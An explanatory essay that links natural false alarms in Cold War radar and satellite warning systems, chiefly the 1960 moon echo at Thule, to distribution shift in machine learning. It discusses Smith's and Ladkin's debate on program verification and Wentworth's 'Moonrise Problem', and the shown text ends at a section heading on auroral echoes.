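# Moon Echoes, Aurora, Sun Glint and Birds: Natural False Alarms in Warning Systems and Distribution Shift in Machine Learning

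## How a sensor signal becomes an alarm, and what distribution shift means

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that warns a government of an attack by bombers or missiles. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars across the far north of Alaska and Canada, began operating in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union later built missile-warning radars and satellites with infrared detectors. These sensors respond to any echo or infrared source that is strong enough, whatever its origin. The rising moon, sunlight on clouds and flying birds have all produced signals that resembled an attack, while auroral echoes and radio noise from the sun have prevented radars from detecting targets.

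Machine learning has a problem that looks similar. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, and it can fail badly when the inputs it receives in use differ from those examples. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. The military cases can be used to test ideas about it, because engineers wrote the rules of the older warning systems by hand, and we can often identify the rule that failed to reject a natural signal.

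### What the sensors measure

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and picks up the echoes. The delay between pulse and echo gives the distance, at about 12 microseconds for each nautical mile out and back. The antenna's direction gives the bearing. If the object is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency, a change known as the Doppler shift. An aircraft closing at 300 knots changes the frequency by about one part in a million. To detect such a small change, the DEW Line's engineers needed an extremely steady reference oscillator. Naka and Ward (2000), in *Distant Early Warning Line Radars*, recall that they had to cushion it even against the footsteps of people near the radar.

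A radar measures an echo's delay, bearing and Doppler shift. To conclude from these that the echo came from a bomber, someone has to make assumptions about how bombers fly and what else might return such an echo.

A launch-detection satellite looks for hot rocket exhaust by passively measuring how bright each spot in its field of view is in a narrow band of infrared. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, infer that Soviet satellites used a band near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, where the hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in exhaust radiate strongly. The same gases in the cold air below absorb most of the sunlight at those wavelengths, so the earth looks fairly dark. The air also absorbs light from the exhaust, so the plume becomes visible only once the missile has climbed to 10–15 km if the band is near 2.7 micrometres, or 30–40 km if it is near 4.3. Choosing such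 a band reduces false alarms but delays the warning, and this trade-off is set before any computer processes the data.

More filtering comes afterwards. The American Defense Support Program satellites, which date from about 1970, sweep a row of roughly 6,000 detectors across the image of the earth every ten seconds. Electronics on board remove most of the slowly varying natural background, and the satellites send only about half a percent of the data to the ground. According to the U.S. Space Force, the newer Space-Based Infrared System sends down its raw data instead, so computers on the ground do the filtering.

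### From echo to bell

The DEW Line's alarm is a good example to follow from end to end because it was simple and its designer, Naka, later described it in print. The engineers built a bell because the Arctic stations would have few staff and because people are poor at watching for rare events. An ordinary air-defence radar station of the early 1950s needed several hundred people, ten to fifteen of them operators at screens. The Arctic stations were to have about ten people in all, most of them busy with other work. Psychologists at Lincoln Laboratory, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research centre that developed the radars, asked volunteers in a dark room to press a button whenever a voltmeter's needle moved. After twenty minutes, the volunteers were missing 40% of the signals.

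The radar sent 400 pulses a second while its antenna turned twice a minute. Each radar had six range gates, circuits that let through only echoes arriving within a chosen window of 30 microseconds, equivalent to a band of distance about 2.5 nautical miles deep. A filter then removed signals at the pulse rate and its multiples. This cut out echoes from hills and other fixed objects, which are the same from every pulse. An integrator averaged the remaining echoes, about a hundred for each pass of the beam across a target. The averaged signal moved a needle across a dial. A second, adjustable needle set the threshold, the signal level above which the system reports a detection. When the first needle touched the second, the contact closed a switch and the bell rang.

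On the DEW Line, a person then reported the detection to a central post in the United States. Later missile-warning systems have the same parts on a larger scale. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, describes sensors that feed computers, which feed four command posts. The satellites' readings are compared with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches, but other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give similar signatures. Duty officers therefore often confer about events that turn out to be harmless. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences, some of which followed changes to the sensors, and another 78 about possible threats to North America.

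*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command rulebook that divides the same work into detection, discrimination (deciding whether a launch threatens anyone who matters to the US) and notification. The rulebook's definition of detection lists aurora and solar glare among the background noise. According to the rulebook, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

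### The price of one false alarm a day

A false alarm is a report of a target when none is there, and a miss is a failure to report a real target. For a given sensor and a given way of processing its signal, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, because it excludes more random fluctuations and also more of the weak echoes from real aircraft. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect.

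The DEW Line's designers wanted no more than one false alarm a day from each radar. Naka and Ward turn that wish into a number. The beam was 3.6 degrees wide, so a full turn of the antenna had 100 beam positions. At each position the alarm made a separate yes-or-no decision for each of six gates, and the antenna turned twice a minute for the 1,440 minutes of a day:

100 × 6 × 2 × 1,440 = 1,728,000 decisions a day

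One false alarm a day therefore requires a false-alarm probability of about 6 in 10 million for each decision. With a standard this strict, the radar needed an echo some twenty times as strong as the noise to detect an aircraft nine times out of ten on a single sweep. This limited its range against a B-29, a large propeller bomber, to about 70 nautical miles. The stations were 100 miles apart, and Naka and Ward call the coverage uncomfortably marginal.

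In the simplest textbook case, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially as the threshold rises. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) sets out this case as a benchmark. The probability of a false alarm is e^(−λ), where λ is the threshold divided by the average output from noise alone. At 1,728,000 decisions a day, a λ of about 14.4 gives about one false alarm a day. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays the same, λ falls to 7.2 and the rate rises to about 1,300 a day.

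The real equipment was more sensitive than that, because averaging a hundred echoes makes the curve steeper. In Lincoln Laboratory's tests, a threshold setting of 35 gave two false alarms an hour, 40 gave about one a week, and 50 gave none. Raising the setting by a seventh, from 35 to 40, cut the rate more than three-hundredfold. The rate depends only on the ratio of noise to threshold, so if the dial was linear, a one-seventh increase in background noise at a setting of 40 would have brought the rate back to two an hour.

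The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after the alarm. Ordinary air-defence radars of the time accepted one on every turn of the antenna, or every ten seconds, because operators were watching and the next few sweeps would show whether the alarm was real. Under the rulebook that Hayes analyses, commanders similarly accept more false reports of short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field in exchange for speed, whereas warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has to be unambiguous.

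The DEW Line calculation has a large gap because it covers only receiver noise, the random electrical hiss in the radar's own circuits. Naka and Ward acknowledge in a parenthesis that real echoes also compete with clutter from the ground, the sea, rain and aurora, but they leave clutter out of the calculation. The figure of 6 in 10 million is therefore the chance that receiver noise alone sets off the alarm, and it doesn't measure how often a storm or an aurora would.

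In practice, the alarms had problems. At a training site in Illinois, the crew wired the radar to the same power supply as the heating and ventilating compressors, and the alarm was liable to go off whenever a compressor started. Birds caused trouble for a second type of radar on the line. Crews eventually switched off the automatic alarms on the main search radars, and Naka and Ward think this was most likely because the receivers were hard to tune. Long tests of the equipment had matched the theory, but the account gives no count of false alarms at the Arctic stations, so we can't tell how close they came to one a day.

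Errors in the assumed background also grow between the sensor and the warning. *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures* (Turner, 1969) describes a hypothetical system that issues a warning after counting 11 missile launches within five minutes. If its sensors produce 10 false detections an hour at random times, the system issues a false warning about once in 600 years. At 20 an hour, it issues three every two years, and at 50 an hour, about eight a day.

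Even these figures assume that the false detections are independent of one another, and natural ones may not be. Turner held the total at about 21 detections an hour, which gives two false warnings a year if they are independent. If they all came in pairs, the false warnings rose to 149 a year, and if they came in threes, to more than 1,000. Pairs could occur if one natural event set off two sensors and the computer failed to match the two signals. The numbers are invented, but the effect follows from arithmetic. To work out the false-warning rate, a designer therefore needs to know how natural false detections cluster as well as their average rate.

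### Distribution shift

Here x stands for an input, such as a photograph, and y for its correct label, such as "stop sign". P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. Distribution shift, which can happen in several quite different ways, means that P(x), P(y|x) or both differ between the examples a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

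Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that then has to work at night. Dark pictures have become common, but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed.

The frequencies of the classes can change instead. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines this "label shift" as a change in P(y) while each class goes on producing the same kinds of input. Flu causes the same cough in July as in January, but in January many more of the people coughing have it. The best guess for a given cough changes even though the cough does not. (Attacks are so rare that this matters a great deal for how far to believe an alarm.)

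A new class is a kind of thing that was absent from the training examples. Hodge and colleagues imagine a car built for Europe encountering a Chinese road sign. If the car's classifier can output only the labels of European signs, every possible output is wrong.

Hodge and colleagues count a broken sensor as covariate shift, which seems reasonable for a camera that has begun to blur its pictures. Their example of one piece of software working in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit fits less well. A reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot day, so P(y|x) has changed as well. Sensor faults are better treated separately in any case, because the world has not changed and the remedy is a repair.

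Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, after a new law lowers the alcohol limit for drivers, a breath reading that used to pass can now fail. Researchers do not all classify shifts the same way. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of a new class, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts new classes under concept shift.

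The division into P(x) and P(y|x) also breaks down in the cases that matter most here, where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the old P(y|x) is arbitrary for such inputs because no old data constrain it, so the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value. The paper instead pairs new inputs with old ones, mostly close neighbours, and compares their labels. This gives a well-defined answer, but the answer depends on how one measures closeness. If a radar's designers never considered the moon, we cannot tell from their data whether the right label for a moon echo has "changed", even if the label is obvious to a person.

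A single input unlike anything the system was built or trained on is called out-of-distribution, or OOD. It is near if it resembles a known class and far if it does not. For a classifier of dog breeds, a wolf is near and a chest X-ray is far. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting such inputs, describes a near input as one from a new class in a familiar visual style, which makes it harder to detect than a far input, whose style also differs. Both terms are relative to the training data, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes explicit, so a wolf is not OOD for a model trained on wolves.

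Early warning has a clear example of a near input, though a man-made one. In January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Its configuration differed from that of the rockets usually launched there. Forden and colleagues argue that on Russian radars its speed, altitude and the parts it shed matched those of an American Trident missile. They think it nearly certain that the radars' computers were programmed to raise an alarm at such a pattern.

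### Rules set by hand

Nobody trained the DEW Line on examples, but its builders made design assumptions about the inputs and conditions it would meet. One was aircraft speed, which determined the depth of the range gate. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 2.5 nautical miles in the thirty seconds the antenna takes to rotate, so a gate 2.5 nautical miles deep catches it at least once. A faster aircraft, such as the B-47 jet bomber, could cross the gate between two sweeps, and a later version of the alarm used three gates side by side to make sure of catching it. An even earlier assumption was that bombers have propellers. Lincoln Laboratory had experimented with listening for the drone that propeller blades add to a radar echo, and had to look for other sounds once Soviet jets seemed likely.

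Modern radar detectors also rely on assumptions, usually a statistical model. Rouzoumka and colleagues note that the classical designs assume clutter and noise have a particular mathematical form, and that these designs control the false-alarm rate less well when the real sea behaves differently.

Whether this makes a relay and a needle comparable to a trained classifier is a separate, open question. The DEW Line had no training set, so its inputs had no original P(x) to shift away from, unless the designers' expectations count as one. An engineer could also look up the figure of 300 knots and correct it. The conditions a trained model has learned to handle can differ from those its designers specified. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare road sign that a car is meant to handle but that appears in too few training pictures for the model to learn it.

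## The moon echo of 1960 and the limits of a correct program

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning radar at Thule, in north-west Greenland, reported a possible attack when the moon rose into its beams. Thule was the first of three radar sites in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) and had reached initial operating status four days earlier. The system was meant to give North America at least 15 minutes' warning of missiles coming over the Arctic. The case became well known in computer science because no part had broken. The radar detected a real echo from the moon, and the designers' rules turned it into a warning.

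### An alarm without a predicted impact

The fullest official account is Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the US Air Defense Command. Thule had four AN/FPS-50 search radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar sent out two flat fans of radio energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and swept them from side to side every few seconds. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would pass through the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer was to use position fixes like these to work out the missile's path and predict where it would land to within 300 miles.

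On 5 October the radar detected something in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper fan. The display at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs went to alarm level five, then the highest. No impact predictions followed, and NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Ray doesn't mention the often-repeated figure of 99.9 per cent certainty. Wright (2015) gives it in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, but warns that accounts of the day range from calm checking to near panic.

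Twenty minutes is far too long for a missile. At a distance of 3,000 km the two fans are about 180 km apart, and a climbing missile would cover that in a minute or two. But 20 minutes is also rather short for the moon, which climbs by at most about 3.5 degrees an hour at Thule's latitude and so needs an hour to move from the middle of one fan to the middle of the other. The fans had some thickness, and Ray may mean the gap between the last report from the lower fan and the first from the upper one. That gap could be 20 minutes if the moon's echo was strong enough to register a little outside the beams' nominal edges.

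### How the moon could look near

The usual explanation is that the radar got the moon's distance wrong. Because the pulses are identical, a simple radar can't distinguish which one produced a given echo, so it matches each echo to the latest pulse. This works as long as each echo returns before the next pulse leaves. If an echo returns later, the radar measures the delay from too late a pulse and calculates a distance that is too short.

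The longest distance a radar can measure without this confusion is c/2f, where c is the speed of light and f is the number of pulses a second. The 2 is there because the pulse has to travel out and back. For anything farther away,

apparent range = true range modulo c/2f

which means that one subtracts c/2f from the true range as many times as it will go and keeps the remainder.

A worked example needs the radar's pulse rate, which ArmsNet, an anonymous online database, lists as 27 pulses a second for the AN/FPS-50, with each pulse lasting 2 milliseconds. The entry may describe the radar after a modernisation in 1971, so the rate is only illustrative here, but two other figures are consistent with it. Pulses of that length and rate fill 5.4 per cent of each second, and Ray gives the companion tracking radar an average power that is exactly 5.4 per cent of its peak power. The Federation of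 American Scientists' page *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS)* puts the search radar's range at about 3,000 nautical miles, or 5,556 km, which is close to the 5,552 km that c/2f gives at 27 pulses a second.

Suppose the moon is 240,000 miles away, the round figure that magazines used at the time. That is about 386,240 km, and the echo takes nearly 2.6 seconds. In that time the radar sends another 69 pulses, and the echo comes in 21 milliseconds after the last of them:

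386,240 − 69 × 5,551.7 ≈ 3,170 km

That is roughly the distance from Thule to north-west Russia, so the moon would have appeared just where the designers expected missiles.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. The apparent range would be about 5,740 km at 26 pulses a second and about 800 km at 28. The moon's distance also varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month, enough to run the remainder through its whole span several times. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling from Today I Found Out, has the computer reporting objects 3,500 km away. Increasing the moon's distance by less than a tenth of one per cent would change the calculated range from 3,170 km to 3,500 km, so the retelling is compatible with the arithmetic, but almost any other figure would be too.

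Whatever the exact pulse rate, the moon's echo was bound to show up at some false range within the radar's span if the equipment could detect it, and it could. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance. The moon is nearly a hundred times as far away as a missile at 4,000 km, which weakens its echo by a factor of about 90 million. But the moon's disc covers about 9.5 trillion square metres. Even if it returns only a few per cent of the energy that a perfect reflector of that size would, its echo is several thousand times as strong as that of a warhead with a radar cross-section of one square metre.

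The echo was also fairly compact, because most of the energy comes back from a patch of the moon a few miles across. Eliot explains in *Moon Bounce Elint*, a declassified CIA article about using the moon to listen to Soviet radars, that scientists had expected the moon to scatter radio waves like a rough ball. Reflections from the rim would then have arrived 11.6 milliseconds after those from the nearest point, and the echo would have appeared on radar as a smear some 1,700 km deep. Eliot shows that the reflected pulses vary in strength and length but keep much of their original shape.

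The beams were sweeping, which makes the detection harder to explain, because the antenna would normally have been pointing elsewhere when an echo returned 2.6 seconds later. Either a beam had swung back by then, or the echo was strong enough for the antenna to pick it up from the side, in which case the radar would have got the bearing wrong as well.

### Too many echoes

An apparent range of a few thousand kilometres explains why the computer processed the moon's echoes, but not why the alarm reached level five, because the moon did not move like a missile. The earth's rotation and the moon's own motion together change its distance from Thule by at most one or two hundred metres a second. By Ray's figures, a missile would take 33 to 46 minutes to fly 5,000 miles or more, so it would average at least 3 km a second.

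McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, explains this in the memoir *BMEWS*. McManus writes that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not match the system's model of a threat, but the number of echoes overwhelmed the computer, which sent thousands of warnings to NORAD. The geometry makes such numbers plausible. If each fan was about a degree thick, according to ArmsNet, the moon took at least a quarter of an hour to climb through one, and the beam passed it every few seconds. The radar would have detected the moon hundreds of times in each fan, compared with a handful of times for a missile.

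McManus's memoir is only partly reliable. It describes how NORAD's staff closed the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, whereas Ray places the command centre in a three-storey windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. McManus also belonged to the crew of the tracking radar, which was not finished until July 1961, and so probably heard about the alarm from others. *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of Brainerd Holmes, who had run the BMEWS project, gives another version. In it, the echoes looked exactly like those of much nearer missiles, and Holmes, woken by a telephone call at home, worked out the cause from a description of the signals.

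These accounts can be reconciled. On a screen that showed range and bearing, a moon echo could look like a missile. The computer tried and failed to fit a path to it, so it made no impact predictions. The alarm level still went up, presumably because it depended partly on how many objects had crossed the fans. That explanation is a guess, but Ray reports that electrical interference later caused alarms in a single fan, which suggests that the system could raise a warning without a complete trajectory. In the terms of the previous section, the moon's echo was a near input in range and a far one in speed and duration, and the alarm logic gave too little weight to speed and duration.

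### Marking the pulses

Ray says only that engineers devised a permanent fix that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. McManus, who saw it in use, describes the fix, which the technicians called the Moon Gater. When the moon was due to rise in one of the radar's sectors, the crew switched it on, and it shifted the receivers to a new frequency every second and a half. Echoes from the moon then arrived at a frequency the receivers were no longer tuned to.

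McManus mentions only the receivers, but the transmitters must have shifted frequency too, or the radar would have lost the missiles as well. An echo from a missile returns within 37 milliseconds, nearly always before the next shift. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, so one or two shifts always occur before it arrives. Two alternating frequencies would not be enough, because after two shifts the receiver would be back on the frequency of the original pulse. With three or more in rotation, the moon's echo never matches the receiver's frequency. In effect, the frequency marks when each pulse was sent, which is the information the radar had lacked.

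The shifting left the receivers slightly out of tune, and the lights in the monitoring room, which were green for normal and red for failure, routinely turned yellow. The fix also depended on knowing when the moon would rise. Astronomers can predict that years ahead, but the fix would be useless against something nobody had thought of.

Other unforeseen sources of false alarms soon appeared. Signal generators used in maintenance and vehicles driving near the reflectors set off false reports until the staff moved the generators into screened rooms and fitted the vehicles with suppressors. Then satellites and their fragments began to trigger alarms in both fans at Thule and at the second site, in Alaska. The planners had known about satellites, since the launch of Sputnik in 1957 had persuaded the Air Force to build the system, but it took a modification in July 1961 to deal with these alarms.

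### A known fact that the designers left out

Wright writes that nobody had considered the moon while designing the system, and McManus says much the same. But the designers could have known about moon echoes, since the US Army had received radar echoes from the moon in 1946. Eliot wrongly dates the first detection of a man-made signal from the moon to 1948, but also reports that many experiments over the next few years proved such echoes could be picked up reliably.

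The Navy had already used moon echoes for communication. In January 1960, eight months before the alarm, The New York Times (1960) reported a public demonstration in which the Navy sent messages and a photograph of an aircraft carrier between Washington and Hawaii by bouncing them off the moon. The newspaper gave the delay as about two and a half seconds and the frequency as around 400 megacycles (megahertz), close to the 404 to 446 megahertz that BMEWS used. Each reflector at Thule had about twelve times the area of one of the Navy's 84-foot-wide dishes. Anyone who compared the two systems could have predicted that Thule would detect echoes from the moon.

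Nobody seems to have done so, for ordinary reasons. The Navy's engineers wanted a relay that worked while the moon was in view of both ends, and had no cause to think about missile warning. The formal requirement of November 1957 did specify a missile warning system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. According to FAS, a test radar in Trinidad began collecting data on missiles, satellites and meteors in 1959. But the Air Force and its contractor, the Radio Corporation of America, were working on targets within about 2,500 nautical miles, and the moon was too far away to look like a problem.

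The design wrongly assumed that no object farther away than c/2f would return an echo strong enough to detect. This was close enough to the truth for ordinary radars of the 1950s that engineers hardly needed to state it. But BMEWS was powerful enough to detect echoes from the moon, and its engineers had carried over an assumption that no longer held.

Eliot describes how American listening stations later used the same geometry to pick up a Soviet radar called Hen House whenever its beam struck the moon near the horizon. With a search sector of 31.9 degrees, the radar could be heard in California for up to about 18 hours a month. Its operators sometimes set it to follow the moon for as much as half an hour, apparently for practice. By then engineers on both sides clearly knew that the moon reflects a missile-warning radar's signals.

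### Smith's argument from models

Would more careful programming have prevented the alarm? In the 1960s computer scientists began to develop program verification, methods for proving mathematically that a program is correct. By the 1980s the United States was planning a missile defence system that would need at least ten million lines of code. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper written for a congress of physicians opposed to nuclear war, opens with the moon echo at Thule and argues that such proofs could not make the system safe.

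To write a program that deals with something in the world, a programmer first has to form a model of it by deciding which things and properties matter. A program that gives drugs to patients might represent a patient by weight, age and sex. The program then works only on those representations.

Smith insists that models have to leave things out. The drug program ignores the patient's taste in music, for example, and a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. But some omissions matter. Many traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by the metal in them, so they can miss bicycles. Smith once saw a tractor get caught halfway across a junction because the lights allowed only enough time for faster traffic.

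The computer, however, acts in the full world. Traffic lights stop real tractors, and a warning system alerts real bomber crews. Whether the program does any good therefore depends on how well its model fits the world in the respects that matter. Smith says that no theory of this fit exists. Model theory, a branch of logic, covers how statements and programs relate to a model, but not how the model relates to the world.

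A proof of correctness covers only the side that logicians understand. It compares a program, which gives the steps, with a specification, which describes the result those steps should produce. Smith's example is a program that has to split a number C into two factors, A and B. The specification says that A times B must equal C. Someone proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14 and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is valid, but the specification did not rule out 1. Even with that corrected, the program could still return −1 and −14. Smith therefore prefers to say that such a proof shows "relative consistency" rather than correctness.

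The designers of the Thule warning system, or people who shared their picture of the sky, would have written its specification. If that picture left out the moon, the program and the specification would both have left it out, and a proof that the two agreed would still have succeeded. Simulation has the same weakness, since the same designers would have supplied the simulated sky. Use normally exposes such gaps. People trust programs that have worked for a long time in the conditions they were meant for, and they expect some failures along the way. A system for fighting a nuclear war can't be tested like that. Smith predicts that "there will always be another moon-rise" and suggests that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow weapons systems down.

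Smith took the facts from newspaper reports of December 1960, through a 1972 book, and some are doubtful. Smith writes, for example, that an early attempt to override the problem failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable. Ray also mentions cut cables, but blames fishing trawlers and treats the cuts as a separate fault. These doubts don't affect Smith's argument, which depends only on the designers having left out the moon.

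McManus's version complicates it slightly more. If the computer held an accurate model of how missiles move, and the moon's echoes failed to fit it, then the model of the target was good enough, and the gaps were in the assumptions about how far away an echo could come from and how many could arrive at once. Smith can accept this, since a designer has to model those things too. But it shows that the "model" in a warning system is a collection of assumptions, some of which nobody thinks of as describing the world.

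Smith also concedes that trying to prove a program correct forces people to write down their assumptions, and that they often find mistakes while doing so. Suppose someone at Thule had tried to prove that the range on the display always equals the true range of the object. The proof would have failed without an extra premise, that no detectable echo comes from beyond c/2f. An engineer who read that premise might well have asked what beyond that range is big enough to return an echo. Smith goes too far in writing that there is no reason to believe a specification and proof would have brought the problem to light. A proof that took the premise for granted would have missed the moon, but a specification about true distances would at least have put the question in front of someone who could answer it.

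### Ladkin's reply

Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aircraft accidents, accepts much of this in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996) but rejects the general conclusion. Smith says we could not sleep more easily even if every one of these systems were proved correct. Ladkin would sleep more easily, because a system that really has been proved correct is correct. Ladkin says that nearly everyone in software engineering already agrees with the milder claim that a proved program may not do what its users intended.

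Ladkin also goes through the practical obstacles to proof that Smith had listed. Proofs then covered only small programs, but the methods were improving, and Ladkin saw no argument that they could never handle large systems. Human operators are unpredictable, but a specification can state how the system behaves if the crew follow their manual. Such a specification is exact whether or not they do. Ladkin had already written parts of the flight manual for the Airbus A320 in formal logic.

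Smith also says that a system has to be correct at many levels and that we don't know what all of them are. Ladkin thinks we do, and divides a computer system into three parts: requirements, which state what the system is for; hardware, which is the physical equipment; and, between them, "middleware", which is the software together with the parts of hardware design that resemble it. Only middleware can be proved correct, meaning that it logically implies its specification. Hardware can always break, but a specification can allow for that by taking the form "either the hardware has failed or the following condition holds". If the condition doesn't hold, the hardware has failed and an engineer can be called. Nothing similar protects against wrong requirements, so Ladkin agrees with Smith that requirements are the weak point.

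The main disagreement is over the word "model", which Ladkin points out covers two different things. One is like the small copy of an aeroplane that a designer puts in a wind tunnel. The copy is a separate object that resembles the aeroplane only in some ways, so we may reasonably wonder how far to trust it. The other is like the number five when someone counts five oranges in a bowl. Ladkin borrows the philosopher Penelope Maddy's view that the number is a feature of what is in the bowl, so reasoning about it is reasoning about the oranges themselves. Smith's sweeping conclusion requires every program to rest on a model of the first kind, but Ladkin thinks that some programs, such as one that does pure arithmetic, don't.

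Ladkin supports this with an argument from the history of philosophy. John Locke, on one common reading, held that we never perceive things directly, only ideas of them in our minds. George Berkeley replied that we could then never tell whether an idea resembled its object, since we could not compare the two. Ladkin makes the same objection to Smith. If programmers could reach the world only through models, they could never judge whether a model was any good. Since they sometimes can, they must have some other access to the world, and in those cases they could describe it directly in the specification, without a model.

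Finally, Smith says that every abstraction does "violence" to its subject. Ladkin finds no argument for this. Calling a jacket red leaves out its size, buttons and pockets, but the statement is still true.

Ladkin's reply changes little about the moon example, and Ladkin comes close to saying so. The paper lists the early-warning system among the cases where nobody can establish exactly how well the requirements match what the users want. Ladkin says correctness can be guaranteed for some mathematical programs and for what the paper calls boring systems, whose specifications contain only safety properties, meaning rules about what must never happen. A missile-warning system needs more than safety properties, because it has to report correctly on whatever may appear in the sky.

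The two supporting arguments also fit Thule poorly. The designers already had direct access to the world. They could see the moon from the site, and the Navy had measured its echo at nearly the same frequency. Their difficulty was knowing which of countless accessible facts belonged in the specification, and Berkeley doesn't help with that. The red jacket is a fair answer to the charge of violence, because a description that leaves something out can still be true. But a warning system also applies a rule to every signal it receives, and a rule such as "treat every echo as coming from within 5,552 km" implies a false distance for the moon, even though its author never had the moon in mind.

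Ladkin is right that Smith has not shown proof to be hopeless in every case. Smith's argument does hold for Thule, although writing the specification might itself have raised the question of moon echoes.

### The Moonrise Problem

Both of them assume that people write the model down. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asks whether a learned model could do better. Wentworth's "Moonrise Problem" is to design a nuclear-warning system that would cope with moonrises and other surprises without its engineers having to think of them, and to prove mathematically that it would. Wentworth agrees with Smith that ordinary program verification can't prove this, and looks for a different kind of proof.

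The proposal starts from today's image generators, which turn random noise into realistic pictures and in doing so represent which pictures are likely. Wentworth imagines a future system that does the same for many kinds of data together, including satellite images, radar readings and newspaper headlines. It could also predict, by working out which readings are likely given everything else it has received, and it would keep learning while in use.

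The obvious way to get a warning from the system would be to add an output bit that means "a nuclear exchange has begun" and train the system on labelled examples, but the only real examples are the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which would probably mislead more than help. The engineers could make up examples by imagining what the radar might show in peace and in war, but anyone who leaves the moon out of a specification will also leave it out of the made-up data.

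Wentworth therefore looks inside the system. If it predicts the world well, it presumably has some internal quantity, called a latent variable, that tracks whether a nuclear exchange has begun, because so much else would depend on that. This variable might be a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, or something more complicated. The Moonrise Problem asks which mathematical properties of the variable, if proved, would be enough to show that an alarm connected to it would work in situations nobody had planned for.

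Wentworth's tentative list begins with the assumption, which needs no proof, that the system is good at predicting raw data, even data unlike its training data. Without this assumption, one could never rule out bizarre possibilities, such as the laws of physics changing overnight. Wentworth accepts it because it concerns only the system's capability, and a system that lacks this capability is probably not very dangerous yet.

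The next thing to prove is that the system has found a real pattern in the world, one that later models cannot discard. In the same way, Einstein's theory of gravity had to give the same answers as Newton's wherever Newton's had predicted correctly. Wentworth wants a definition of "pattern" with a similar guarantee, so that any later model that disagreed with it where the pattern had already succeeded would have to predict worse.

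The last item links the variable to the human concept. When data fall into clusters, many different systems that learn to predict the data will probably store which cluster each item belongs to. They will probably also keep that information separate from everything else, because they use it often and mixing it with other information would make it harder to use. Wentworth calls this convergent factorisation. If one could prove it for the variable that tracks nuclear war, across a range of systems wide enough to include the human brain, there would be reason to believe that the variable matches what people mean by "nuclear war". Scans of human brains might one day allow a direct check.

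This would supply part of what Smith said was missing, a theory of how a model relates to the world. But the list is a plan for a proof, and no one has stated the theorems yet. Wentworth says the list may lack something essential, and it does seem to in at least two places.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about capability. Thule raised its alarm four days after it began operating, with a new and unusually powerful radar. A learned system at Thule would have had few readings from that radar, and perhaps none of a moonrise. It would have had to predict the echo by connecting the radar's frequency and power with what others already knew about the moon. A system with access to newspapers might have made that connection, since they had reported the Navy's demonstration. But assuming that it would have done so leaves out most of what went wrong in 1960.

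Rare events are also a problem. A system can predict everyday data very well and still be badly wrong about how a nuclear war would begin, because its predictions hardly ever depend on the answer. The guarantee borrowed from physics applies only where the pattern has already been predicting correctly, and no pattern has a record of predicting nuclear exchanges. Convergent factorisation, even if proved, would show that the variable stands for the right thing, but not that the system sets it correctly when the radar shows something new. The assumption about capability would have to cover rare, decisive cases explicitly, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that in advance.

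Another limit Wentworth discusses is that the human concept itself may stop being well defined. Suppose that vehicles fall neatly into cars and trucks, and then manufacturers start to build every kind of vehicle in between. The old labels still work for the old vehicles, but there is no definite answer to whether a new one is a car or a truck. The concept of a "nuclear exchange" could become unclear in a similar way. Wentworth expects that a system could at least detect that the old pattern no longer fit, report an error and call in a person.

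## Auroral clutter and solar radio noise: a background that changes

The designers at Thule had not accounted for the moon. Northern radars also had trouble when the background changed but the targets stayed the same. An aurora can fill a large part of a radar's view with real echoes, some moving as fast as aircraft. The sun occasionally emits bursts of radio noise strong enough to mask the echo of a real target.

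### How an aurora returns an echo

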